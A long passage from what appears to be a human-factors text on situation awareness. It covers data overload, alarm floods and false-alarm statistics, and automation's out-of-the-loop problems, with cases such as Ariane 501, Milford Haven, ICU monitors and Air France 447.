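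Other evidence is less direct. Schulz and colleagues cite a surgical safety checklist and a new hospital system for giving drugs, both of which reduced deaths or other harm. They interpret both as aids to awareness, because the checklist makes the team share information and the drug system includes spoken or audible prompts and reminders. However, a checklist can also prevent a mistake just by making someone carry out a step, so fewer deaths don't show that people understood the situation better.

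Removing one demon can also cause another. A designer may add so much to the screen to spare an operator's memory that the operator faces data overload. An amber light that kept flashing might well have saved Flight 401, but pilots would soon learn to ignore such lights if the cockpit had one for every minor deviation.

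## Data overload and how displays can reduce it

Researchers disagree about what causes data overload, one of the eight SA demons, and therefore about what a display should do to help.

### Two accounts of the problem

Endsley treats overload as a problem of flow, in which data arrive faster than people can absorb them. Better organisation of the data helps the two rates match. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) report of her talk on the demons of situation awareness, she advised companies to alter the flow of data so that workers find it more manageable.

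*Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) describes an intelligence analyst who had 24 hours to report on the command structures of a country that none of his colleagues had been following. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents. He estimated he could scan 15,000 a day, so looking at them all would have taken nearly three days. If two-thirds of the documents had been copies or minor updates of others, and software had grouped them with the originals, he would have had 14,000 to scan, just within his limit. But even working round the clock, he would have had only about six seconds for each, and he might still not have recognised the ones that mattered.

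In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth examine three ways to describe overload, each of which leads to a different remedy. If the problem is clutter, the designer should put less on the screen, and if it is workload, software should take over some of the reading. They think people are overloaded mainly because they can't tell which parts of the data are significant.

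They argue that the significance of data depends on context, so no fixed filter can determine it. At a waterworks, for example, a pump that starts at six in the morning is routine because people are getting up. If the same pump starts at three, a pipe may have burst. If it doesn't start at six, that is significant too, even though it produces no data. A designer could write a rule for each of these cases, but would also have to anticipate others that need rules, such as public holidays and large fires.

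Workload still matters. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report a simulation in which people supervised several Tomahawk missiles at once. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. The point of overload varies with the task, the training and the amount of automation, so 16 is not a general limit. But the result shows that a person can have too much to do even when software handles all the manual control. A supervisor with only eight missiles could still overlook the one reading that matters, which is the kind of failure Woods and colleagues are concerned with.

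### Analysts investigating a lost rocket

Patterson and colleagues studied this kind of failure with ten professional intelligence analysts, who had 7 to 30 years' experience. The analysts investigated the loss of Ariane 501, the first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. Engineers had reused software from the slower Ariane 4. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large a number for that software to handle, so the main and backup guidance systems shut down together. The rocket exploded soon after lift-off with the four Cluster scientific satellites, worth $500 million, on board.

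Most of the analysts had some related expertise, but none had been following this rocket. Each had to give a short briefing on when and why the accident happened and what its immediate effects were. They worked from a database of about 2,000 documents, mostly from the trade press and similar sources. About 60% dealt with the accident, 35% gave useful background and only 5% were irrelevant, including articles about women named Ariane. Removing the irrelevant ones would therefore have left about 1,900 documents. The researchers judged nine documents especially informative.

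The analysts could search by keyword, sort the results by date or relevance, and copy passages into a text file. They thought aloud as they worked. The researchers excluded two analysts from the results. One had investigated a different satellite failure, and the other would not finish without a printer because he normally compared documents side by side on paper and marked the discrepancies.

The other eight analysts narrowed their searches to between 22 and 419 documents, opened 4 to 29, and relied heavily on one to four. Even the most thorough analyst opened less than 2% of the database. Patterson and colleagues compared the four who relied on at least one of the nine best documents with the four who relied on none. They checked each briefing against a list of 20 topics.

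| Average per analyst | Relied on at least one of the best documents | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents opened | 22 | 7 |
| Topics described accurately | 9 | 7.5 |
| Topics described vaguely | 2 | 1.5 |
| Topics described inaccurately | 0 | 1.5 |
| Topics not mentioned | 9 | 9.5 |

(Patterson and colleagues print averages of 11 accurate and 6.75 unmentioned topics for the better group, but their scores for the four individuals average 9 in both cases.)

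They attribute the difference to persistence, after considering nine other explanations such as skill at searching. This is plausible, but it rests on eight people, and one of them doesn't fit the pattern. He spent 27 minutes, opened none of the nine best documents and still made no errors. The averages also suggest that extra reading improved accuracy much more than coverage, since both groups left out nearly half the topics.

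The mistakes had three sources, one of which was assumptions. For example, one analyst said insurance would cover the loss of the satellites, as it often does, but these satellites were uninsured.

Other errors came from inaccurate documents. The rocket swiveled suddenly because its guidance systems had shut down and it treated their diagnostic data as commands, but one article said the systems had reset in flight and sent inaccurate commands. Two analysts read both this article and a document that contradicted it. One had already moved on to why testing had missed the software error, and he gave no sign of noticing the conflict. The other noticed it and chose the correct account because it was more recent, came from a better source and was not a translation. He overlooked a third document, which he had opened earlier, that would have confirmed his choice.

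The hardest mistakes to avoid came from information that had once been correct. Just after the accident, journalists reported that the Cluster programme was over. A month later, scientists hoped to rebuild one satellite, and after seven months the plan was to rebuild all four. One analyst read an article dated 5 June, opened none of the later reports about the satellites and told his audience that the programme had ended. Checking a second source might not have helped him, because two independent articles from that week could have agreed.

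### Removing and filtering data

The analysts' uncluttered screen showed one document at a time, which made it harder to see that two documents disagreed. Showing fewer items can make each one easier to read, but the operator then has to remember the items that were removed. The analyst who wanted a printer had a good reason, for this task, to want more information in view at once.

Filters are more useful, and nobody could have managed the database without one. One analyst cut 725 results to 419 by excluding everything published before June 1996. This was sensible because earlier articles could not describe the accident, but it might have removed articles mentioning that the satellites had no insurance.

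Poor filtering explains only some of what the weaker group missed. Two of the four ran searches that returned one or none of the nine best documents. The other two had seven and eight of them in their results, among fewer than 200 documents, but opened only two and none, respectively. They chose what to open by date and title, which were poor guides. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" sounds authoritative but was a short abstract with little in it, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software", published four days later, was one of the nine. A better filter would have helped the first pair, but the second pair needed help seeing what was significant in the results they already had, as Woods and colleagues' account would predict.

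Some of the searches were also badly constructed. One analyst searched for documents containing a form of "destroy" or "explode" and also a form of "fail", which would have missed any article about the explosion that didn't use a form of "fail". Patterson and colleagues suggest an interface that shows synonyms together and automatically treats them as alternatives. This would correct this kind of error without requiring analysts to become search specialists, but they would still need to know what to look for.

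### Summaries

A summary can reduce reading without hiding a whole document, but somebody has to decide what to leave out. In an example from Cummings and colleagues, officers had to match missiles to missions. One display listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, with a little filtering. Another presented the information graphically at a higher level, while a search algorithm narrowed down the options. Military personnel generally agreed that the detailed display created too much work, but felt that the graphical one didn't give them enough information to understand the problem fully. These were preliminary opinions, and the displays differed in both graphics and automation, so the comparison can't show which change caused the trouble. A designer could reasonably let officers open the details behind any part of the graphic.

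Language models can now summarise logs, messages and patient notes in seconds, but their summaries could contain all three of the analysts' mistakes. A model that summarised the Ariane articles might add that insurance would cover the satellites, because that is usually true. It might repeat the false explanation of the swivel, which one analyst thought "sounds good". It might also report the end of the Cluster programme if most of the articles dated from the first week. A control-room operator or a nurse would find an omission especially hard to notice, since nothing in a well-written paragraph shows that a fact is missing.

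Several of Patterson and colleagues' design suggestions would make such errors easier to catch. Linking each statement to its source lets readers check it, and showing the date would have revealed that the news about Cluster was months old. Software could also identify articles that repeat a single original, so that readers don't mistake ten copies for ten independent confirmations. Links are little use for omissions, because there is no statement to attach them to. Researchers could measure how common omissions are by comparing a model's summaries with a list of topics, as Patterson and colleagues did with the briefings, and counting missing topics as well as incorrect statements.

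### Letting software set priorities

Software can rank documents instead of shortening them. Patterson and colleagues suggest that it could use features such as the documents' source, length and how often people have opened them, or look for others similar to those the analyst has marked as good. Popularity would be a risky guide after an accident, because the first articles have had the most time to attract readers and are also the most likely to be wrong.

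Even an accurate program would select mostly lesser documents because the best ones are so rare. Suppose it found eight of the nine best Ariane documents and wrongly selected only 5% of the other 1,991. It would recommend about 108 documents, of which only 8, or 7%, would be among the best. No analyst opened more than 29. One analyst did better than this program would with an ordinary keyword search for "software" and "guidance", which returned 66 documents, including seven of the nine. By then he had presumably learned enough about the accident to know which words to use.

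Because such software will make mistakes, Patterson and colleagues want analysts to be able to see why it selected a document and to redirect it easily. Presenting its selections as suggestions, with everything else still accessible, is safer than letting it restrict what people can see. The same problem arises in control rooms when software ranks alarms during an alarm flood.

### Organising data before selecting them

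Woods and colleagues state that "organisation precedes selectivity" is a constraint on any solution to data overload. People need to see how the data fit together before they, or a program, can choose well among them. Displays should therefore organise data to show the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in the user's work.

For the Ariane documents, this could be a timeline with separate rows for the cause of the accident, the satellites and the next launch. The prediction that Cluster was finished would appear at the left of its row, followed by the reports of one and then four replacement satellites. An analyst who started with the earliest article would see that there were later ones. On the row for the next launch, the original forecast of September 1996 would appear well to the left of the actual date, 30 October 1997. The analyst could not determine from the timeline which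 article was right about the swivel, but it could show the conflicting explanations side by side.

Someone has to choose the rows and sort the documents into them. If a program does this and puts an article about insurance under "launch costs", the analyst may never connect it with the satellites. A structure can also become outdated when the situation changes, so people need to be able to rearrange it.

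Endsley groups data by goal, which can greatly reduce the amount an operator has to look at. Suppose a water company's control room has 240 readings on 12 screens, one for each type of equipment, with 20 readings on each. Pressure is falling in one district, and the operator must decide whether to supply it from another reservoir. She needs nine readings, which are spread across five screens. A goal-based screen would show those nine together, with a status mark for each of her six main goals so that she keeps her overview.

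| | Screens by equipment | Screen by goal |
|---|---|---|
| Screens to open | 5 | 1 |
| Items on those screens | 5 × 20 = 100 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
| Share of items that are readings she needs | 9% | 60% |

The number of items falls by 85%, although the company collects the same data. An experienced operator would gain less than this suggests, because she would know where to look and wouldn't read all 100 items. But she would still have to open five screens and remember the figures from one to the next.

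The count also depends on the analysts having listed the right nine readings. Suppose the pressure is falling because firefighters have opened several hydrants, and the only sign is a flow reading that nobody thought relevant to this decision. The operator could study the goal-based screen for a long time without finding the cause. A map of the whole network would show the high flow close to the low pressure, and she might connect them. The designer therefore has good reason to provide both the goal-based screen, for decisions the experts described in their interviews, and the map, for situations none of them foresaw.

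## Alarm floods, alert fatigue and misplaced salience

Salience is how strongly something attracts attention through physical properties such as colour, brightness, size, movement or sound. Misplaced salience, one of the eight SA demons, occurs when a designer makes things more prominent than their importance warrants. A display with this fault can contain every reading an operator needs and still draw her attention to the wrong one.

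Salience depends on contrast. A red symbol is obvious among fifty grey ones, but the operator has to search for it if the other fifty are green, blue and yellow. Suppose the water company's screen shows each running pump in bright green with turning blades, and each stopped pump as a still, dark outline. If one of 30 pumps fails, the other 29 keep moving and the failed one is the least noticeable object on the screen, because the designer has used colour and motion for the normal state. It would be better to draw the running pumps in plain grey and use colour only for the pump that has stopped.

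Designers can misplace sound in the same way. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes the bedside monitors in five intensive-care units in San Francisco. The monitors repeated a three-beep alarm when a patient's heart stopped, but gave a continuous foghorn tone, which staff could not change, when the blood-pressure cuff received an invalid command. The foghorn is hard to justify for the cuff, though it makes sense when the monitor has lost the heart signal and can no longer detect a cardiac arrest.

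Salience is also wasted when many alarms look and sound equally urgent, because the operator can't tell which to deal with first. This contributes to alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can read and act on them. It also contributes to alert fatigue, in which people respond less and less to alerts because so many have been false or unimportant.

### Milford Haven and Three Mile Island

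On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to steady the plant. Throughout that time, pumps sent flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid eventually overflowed into pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

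According to the UK Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) investigation report, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds on average, so even if the operators had divided them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

HSE's summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, says that too many alarms made the operators less effective and that the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have revealed the problem hours earlier. The other causes included poor maintenance, an unassessed change to the plant and the decision to keep the unit running, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

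The 275 alarms came from fewer than 275 faults. Engineers usually set each alarm separately, but one failure can trigger many. When a pump stops, for example, flow and pressure fall, a tank upstream fills and equipment downstream overheats. Each of these changes may have its own alarm, and some alarms will sound repeatedly as readings move back and forth across a limit.

An alarm flood also hampered the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. Its indicator light went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The light therefore misled the operators about the cause of the leak while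 they faced too many alarms about its consequences.

### How many alarms are too many

Two documents set the usual benchmarks for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, is a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The 2016 edition is still current, although ISA announced in 2022 that work on a revision was beginning.

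The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the main figures from the 2016 standard and the third edition of the EEMUA guide. An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
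| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| "Stale" alarms, active for a long period such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Priority of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure given |

The first target is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover, so ten alarms in ten minutes is a generous limit. According to *Understand cure high alarm rates*, an article in the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, operators may manage that rate briefly if each response is as simple as starting a spare pump, but they cannot sustain it. Rates of hundreds of alarms per ten minutes, lasting for hours, are common.

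At Milford Haven, the alarm rate in the final minutes was 25 times the flood threshold. With the recommended mix of priorities, about 14 of the 275 alarms would have been high priority. That is still more than one a minute, but few enough for two people to read.

A good average can hide such a flood. A plant that meets the 1% target can still be in flood for 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, and an 11-minute flood takes up only 0.025% of that month. The highest number of alarms in any ten minutes would reveal the flood. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore uses separate measures for stable and unstable conditions, and points out that operators don't really need alarms when the plant is stable.

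Actual rates can be far above the targets. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators found 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift during one incident at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, or about 12 a minute. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, warns that operators facing as few as 10 a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list to reduce stress.

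A few badly set alarms often produce most of the alarm load. In a petrochemical plant that HPOG describes, nine alarms accounted for 85% of the activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the number of permanently active alarms from 30 to eight. But the average rate fell by only 26%, from one a minute to more than seven every ten minutes, which was still well above the target. Silencing the nine worst alarms would have cut the rate by 85%, so the company must not have fixed them fully, perhaps because it couldn't.

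### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors also produce many alarms, mostly from patients who need no immediate help. Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five San Francisco units, which had 77 beds, during March 2013. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. About 85% were silent text messages, but that left 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

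Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. This figure covers only those six types, though it is often treated as the false share of all hospital alarms. A single patient produced 45% of the alarms judged. That patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven available recordings, called leads, so the monitor kept missing beats. The seventh lead had a signal strong enough for the software to use.

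A true alarm doesn't always require action. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of these, and an implanted device had already stopped each episode. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds that would normally call for treatment. Excluding the 334, about one in 300 of the remaining 3,527 alarms was both true and long enough to treat. All 12 of those episodes were life-threatening, so the nurses could not safely ignore the alarms.

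Some of the alarms were easy to prevent. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular-heartbeat alarm to a silent message.

Other counts vary widely, partly because researchers define false and useful alarms differently. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) cites an older count from a children's intensive-care unit, where staff classed 68% of 2,176 alarms as false and said 5.5% led to a change in treatment. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites figures of 86 to 99.5% for the share of alarms that are false, and 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day.

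Changing the settings can greatly reduce these numbers. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) reported that weekly audible alarms on a heart ward in Boston fell from 87,823 to 9,967 after staff revised the default settings. The study compared one ward before and after the change, so it is better evidence about noise than about patient safety.

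Doctors have a similar problem with medication alerts, which appear when software detects a possible allergy, interaction or wrong dose. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of alerts. A high override rate can be a sign of alert fatigue, which is also a concern for permission prompts from AI agents. But it can also mean that the doctor read the alert and had a good reason to continue, perhaps because the patient had safely taken both drugs for years. Somebody has to review the individual cases to tell which explanation applies.

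### Why rare events make most alarms false

Even a very accurate alarm will be wrong most of the time if the event it detects is rare enough. Three quantities determine the share of alarms that are true:

- The base rate (b) is how often the event occurs.
- The sensitivity (s) is the probability that the alarm sounds when the event occurs.
- The false-alarm rate (f) is the probability that the alarm sounds when the event does not occur.

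The event and the alarm occur together with probability s × b. The alarm sounds without the event with probability f × (1 − b). Bayes' rule gives the share of true alarms by dividing the first probability by the total:

share of true alarms = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a monitor checks for a dangerous rhythm 10,000 times, and the rhythm is present in 10 of those checks, a base rate of 0.1%. If the monitor has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will on average detect the rhythm in 9.9 of the 10 checks and sound a false alarm in 99.9 of the other 9,990. Only 9.9 of the 109.8 alarms, or 9%, are true.

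A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 1% even though 91% of the alarms a nurse heard would be false.

The next table shows how changes to the monitor would affect the result.

| Change | True alarms per 10,000 checks | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 10 | 99.9 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
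| Higher threshold: sensitivity 80%, false-alarm rate 0.2% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Alarm requires two independent signals, each as accurate as the original | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

Better sensitivity hardly helps, because almost all the alarms come from the 9,990 checks without the dangerous rhythm. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms by 80%, but the monitor then misses two of every ten dangerous rhythms. Designers usually accept extra false alarms because a missed event can be fatal.

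Requiring two signals could work well, but only if the signals are independent. Drew and colleagues show a recording in which a patient's movement, possibly tooth-brushing, looked like a dangerous heart rhythm in six of the seven ECG leads. The same movement corrupted the breathing signal, which gave an impossible 162 breaths a minute. The blood-pressure signal was unaffected and would have been a useful second check.

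False alarms have causes besides a low base rate. In the San Francisco study, 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills quickly, were false, compared with 97% for a slow ventricular rhythm. There were fewer true cases of the slow rhythm, but the false-alarm rates must also have differed. Faulty equipment can matter even more. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts for short-term conflicts between aircraft in West African airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them (99.4%) false, and the causes included technical problems. Conflicts are rare, but engineers should look for a fault before attributing such a high share to the base rate.

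### How an operator processes an alarm

Endsley and Jones argue that an operator interprets an alarm using what she already knows, looks for evidence that it is real and then works out its cause, rather than simply acting in response.

Expectancy is the first influence on how people interpret an alarm. If a technician says he will be testing a pump, the operator expects its alarm and will probably dismiss it. Dismissing it is usually right, but a real fault during the test would sound the same. Past experience also creates expectations, so a nurse who has answered 20 false alarms from one bed will expect the next to be false.

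The nurse then looks for confirmation. This is reasonable when only 9% of alarms are true, though the delay can seem dangerous. She might check whether the patient is awake, or whether the blood-pressure trace has changed. The display can make this easy or difficult. Drew's team could use the seven heart leads to settle 94% of the alarms they judged, but the bedside monitors showed only two. Sometimes the one lead that proved an alarm false was not on the screen, and a nurse would have had to print the recording to see it.

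Diagnosis is hardest when many alarms sound together. The order of the alarms may help, since the first is often closest to the cause, but a fast-moving list soon pushes that alarm off the screen. At Milford Haven, operators who read every message correctly would still have needed to connect the alarms to one blocked outlet, so the failure was one of comprehension (Level 2 SA) as well as perception.

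### The evidence for a "cry wolf" effect

Many researchers expect false alarms to make people respond slowly or not at all, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. They distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when it is silent. They expect false alarms to weaken mainly compliance, and missed events to weaken reliance.

Laboratory experiments support the first prediction. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy if they cannot tell which alarms are true. Someone who responds to a random quarter of alarms because a quarter are true will miss three-quarters of the true ones.

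In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a flying task while a cockpit display warned them of other aircraft. When the system was more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less but did the flying task better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alerts were justified because a system that missed conflicts had serious drawbacks. Lower compliance need not be a loss if people use the time it frees for something useful and still catch the real conflicts.

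The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar data from five US facilities to check whether each of 497 conflict alerts was true and whether an aircraft changed course in response. It found that 47% of the alerts were false, and that controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. Facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more failures to respond to true alerts, nor did they have slower responses or more cases of aircraft coming closer than the rules allowed.

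This result is valuable because the controllers were doing their normal work with real aircraft. However, a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect. The controllers also had a radar picture that let them judge conflicts for themselves, and about half of their alerts were true. The study therefore can't show how people respond when nine out of ten alarms are false or when they have no quick way to check an alarm.

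Evidence from hospitals suggests the opposite. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work and found that they took longer to respond when they had been exposed to more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. This fits the cry-wolf theory, but nurses with many alarms may also have had sicker patients and less time. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff remembered hearing. Federal investigators attributed this partly to alarm fatigue, though a single case cannot show how common such failures are.

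The studies suggest that false alarms do the most harm when the operator depends on the alarm for information. The West African controllers were partly protected because other, accurate alerts let them anticipate conflicts. But *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that controllers may disregard a whole group of alarms if false conflict alerts share a sound with the others. Giving each type of alarm its own sound would limit the damage to the unreliable type.

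### Designing better alarms

Endsley and Jones give several principles for alarms, and they most strongly emphasize reducing false ones. Designers can often do this without lowering sensitivity much. In one San Francisco unit, monitors gave 6,196 alarms in a month for changes in part of the heartbeat signal that can indicate poor blood flow to the heart. A change has to last at least a minute to count as a sign of this, but 91% of the alarms did not last that long. A one-minute delay would have removed those alarms, but staff would have received the rest a minute later. For some conditions, such as a stopped heart, even a short delay would be unacceptable.

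A deadband keeps an alarm from sounding repeatedly when a reading hovers around its limit. Suppose a tank's alarm sounds at 90% full and the level ripples between 89.8 and 90.2%. Without a deadband, the alarm will sound with every ripple, but if it resets only when the level falls below 88%, it will sound once. Operators can also "shelve" a faulty alarm, which silences it for a limited time. Without the time limit, they might forget to turn it back on.

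Endsley and Jones also want displays to help people confirm an alarm and diagnose its cause. The alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm should appear beside the clearest ECG lead and the blood-pressure trace. In a control room, software can group the alarms that probably share a cause and keep the first one visible. It should not delete the others, because the grouping may be wrong or a second fault may have occurred during the flood. An overview should show which parts of the plant are in alarm and which are still working normally.

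Adding sound to a visual alarm helps an operator who is looking elsewhere, but both signals must convey the same urgency. Alarms should also interrupt other work no more than their importance warrants. Some designers vary the signal with the system's confidence, so that a possible conflict triggers a mild alert and a probable one a strong alert. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage in three alert levels over two, and called for more research.

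Another principle is that people should not have to rely on alarms. If the display supports projection, the operator can respond before the alarm sounds, as controllers often did with their conflict alerts. The alarm is then a backup for when she misses something.

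## Keeping operators aware when tasks are automated

When an automated process fails, an alarm can alert the operator, but she still has to understand the process well enough to take over. Operators with out-of-the-loop syndrome, the last of the SA demons, have lost that understanding, so they notice failures late and handle them badly.

In slides from 2000, Endsley points out that the operator has to follow both the state of the automation and the state of the system it controls. A pilot may know that the autopilot is on but not that the aircraft is slowing down, or may see the speed falling without realising that the autopilot isn't controlling it.

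### Three ways to fall out of the loop

People monitor a machine less when it has always worked. Researchers call this complacency, although it is often a sensible use of time. If the water company's pump controller has made no mistakes in two years, the operator gains little by checking it every minute, and she has other work to do. But she will probably be looking elsewhere when it makes its first mistake. Partly automated cars carry the same risk, because the driver has to be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the evidence on driver behavior as mixed. Only some studies have found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

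Even an operator who watches closely may understand less than one who does the work. An operator choosing between two reservoirs has to compare their levels with the demand in each district, and making that comparison gives her Level 2 SA. If software makes the choice, she can read the same figures without relating them to one another. Endsley describes this as a shift from active to passive processing. Similarly, a passenger who has been driven to a house three times may still be unable to find it.

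Automation can also take away feedback. In many older aircraft, a pilot flying by hand has to pull harder on the control column as the aircraft slows. When the autopilot makes the correction, she doesn't feel that force and has to notice the loss of speed on an instrument. Telling her to pay more attention won't help much if the instrument is hard to read or missing.

### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later it was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, with the autopilot flying and autothrust controlling the engines. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit.

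At about 02:10 UTC, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight control system also switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

The ice disrupted the airspeed readings for only about a minute, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. He added power but mostly kept the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the ocean at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the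 disconnection, killing everyone on board.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew had never identified the stall. Several features of the cockpit made this harder:

- No display showed the angle at which the wings met the air, which is what determines whether an aircraft stalls.
- The software rejected measurements of this angle when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The stall warning therefore stopped when the aircraft was flying very slowly, and it came back when the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.
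- The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared. At times it directed him to raise the nose.
- The pilots' sidesticks had no mechanical link, so the other co-pilot could not feel that his colleague was pulling back.

Complacency explains little of this, since both co-pilots noticed the disconnection and the loss of airspeed readings almost at once. Missing and misleading feedback explains more, and it also mattered that neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and recovered, so the design did not make the accident inevitable, but it left a surprised crew with poor evidence and very little time to work out the aircraft's state.

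### Which parts of a job to automate

Designers can automate part of a job and leave the rest to the operator. Researchers often distinguish four stages of work that software could take over. At the water company, these could be collecting pressure readings, working out that a pipe has probably burst, choosing another reservoir to supply the district, and opening the valve. Designers can also choose a level of automation for each stage. When choosing a reservoir, for example, the software might list the options, recommend one, go ahead with its choice unless the operator objects, or go ahead without asking.

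Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of such levels in 1995. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. There were five levels:

1. The participant decided without help.
2. The system gave a recommendation and the participant decided.
3. The system chose, but acted only with the participant's consent.
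4. The system acted unless the participant vetoed its choice.
5. The system acted alone.

Endsley and Kiris then made the expert system fail, so participants had to decide for themselves. They timed the decisions and tested awareness by asking about the raw data and what it meant. Participants who had relied on the automation knew the data about as well as those who had worked manually, but understood less of what it meant. The loss was greatest under full automation. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

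Since Level 1 SA held up, the participants had apparently kept looking at the data. Endsley and Kiris reasonably concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss. A brighter display or a reminder to monitor would not have helped these participants much, because they had already seen the information.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) examined which functions matter most. Thirty people did a simulated control task that involved monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each condition assigned a different combination of these functions to the person and the computer, and the automation failed several times.

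| Function | What happened |
|---|---|
| Generating options | Performance was worse when person and computer did this together than when either did it alone |
| Selecting an option | Automating it gave lower workload and higher SA, but only slightly better performance |
| Carrying out the option | Automating it improved performance most in normal conditions, but made recovery from a failure worse |

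In these results, automating decisions did not always lower awareness. Automating the selection of options raised it, perhaps because people had more attention left for the situation. A designer who considered only normal operation would first automate the function whose automation improved routine performance most, but people needed to keep doing that function themselves to recover well.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

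A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates more stages, later stages, or the same stages at a higher level. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated.

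| As automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
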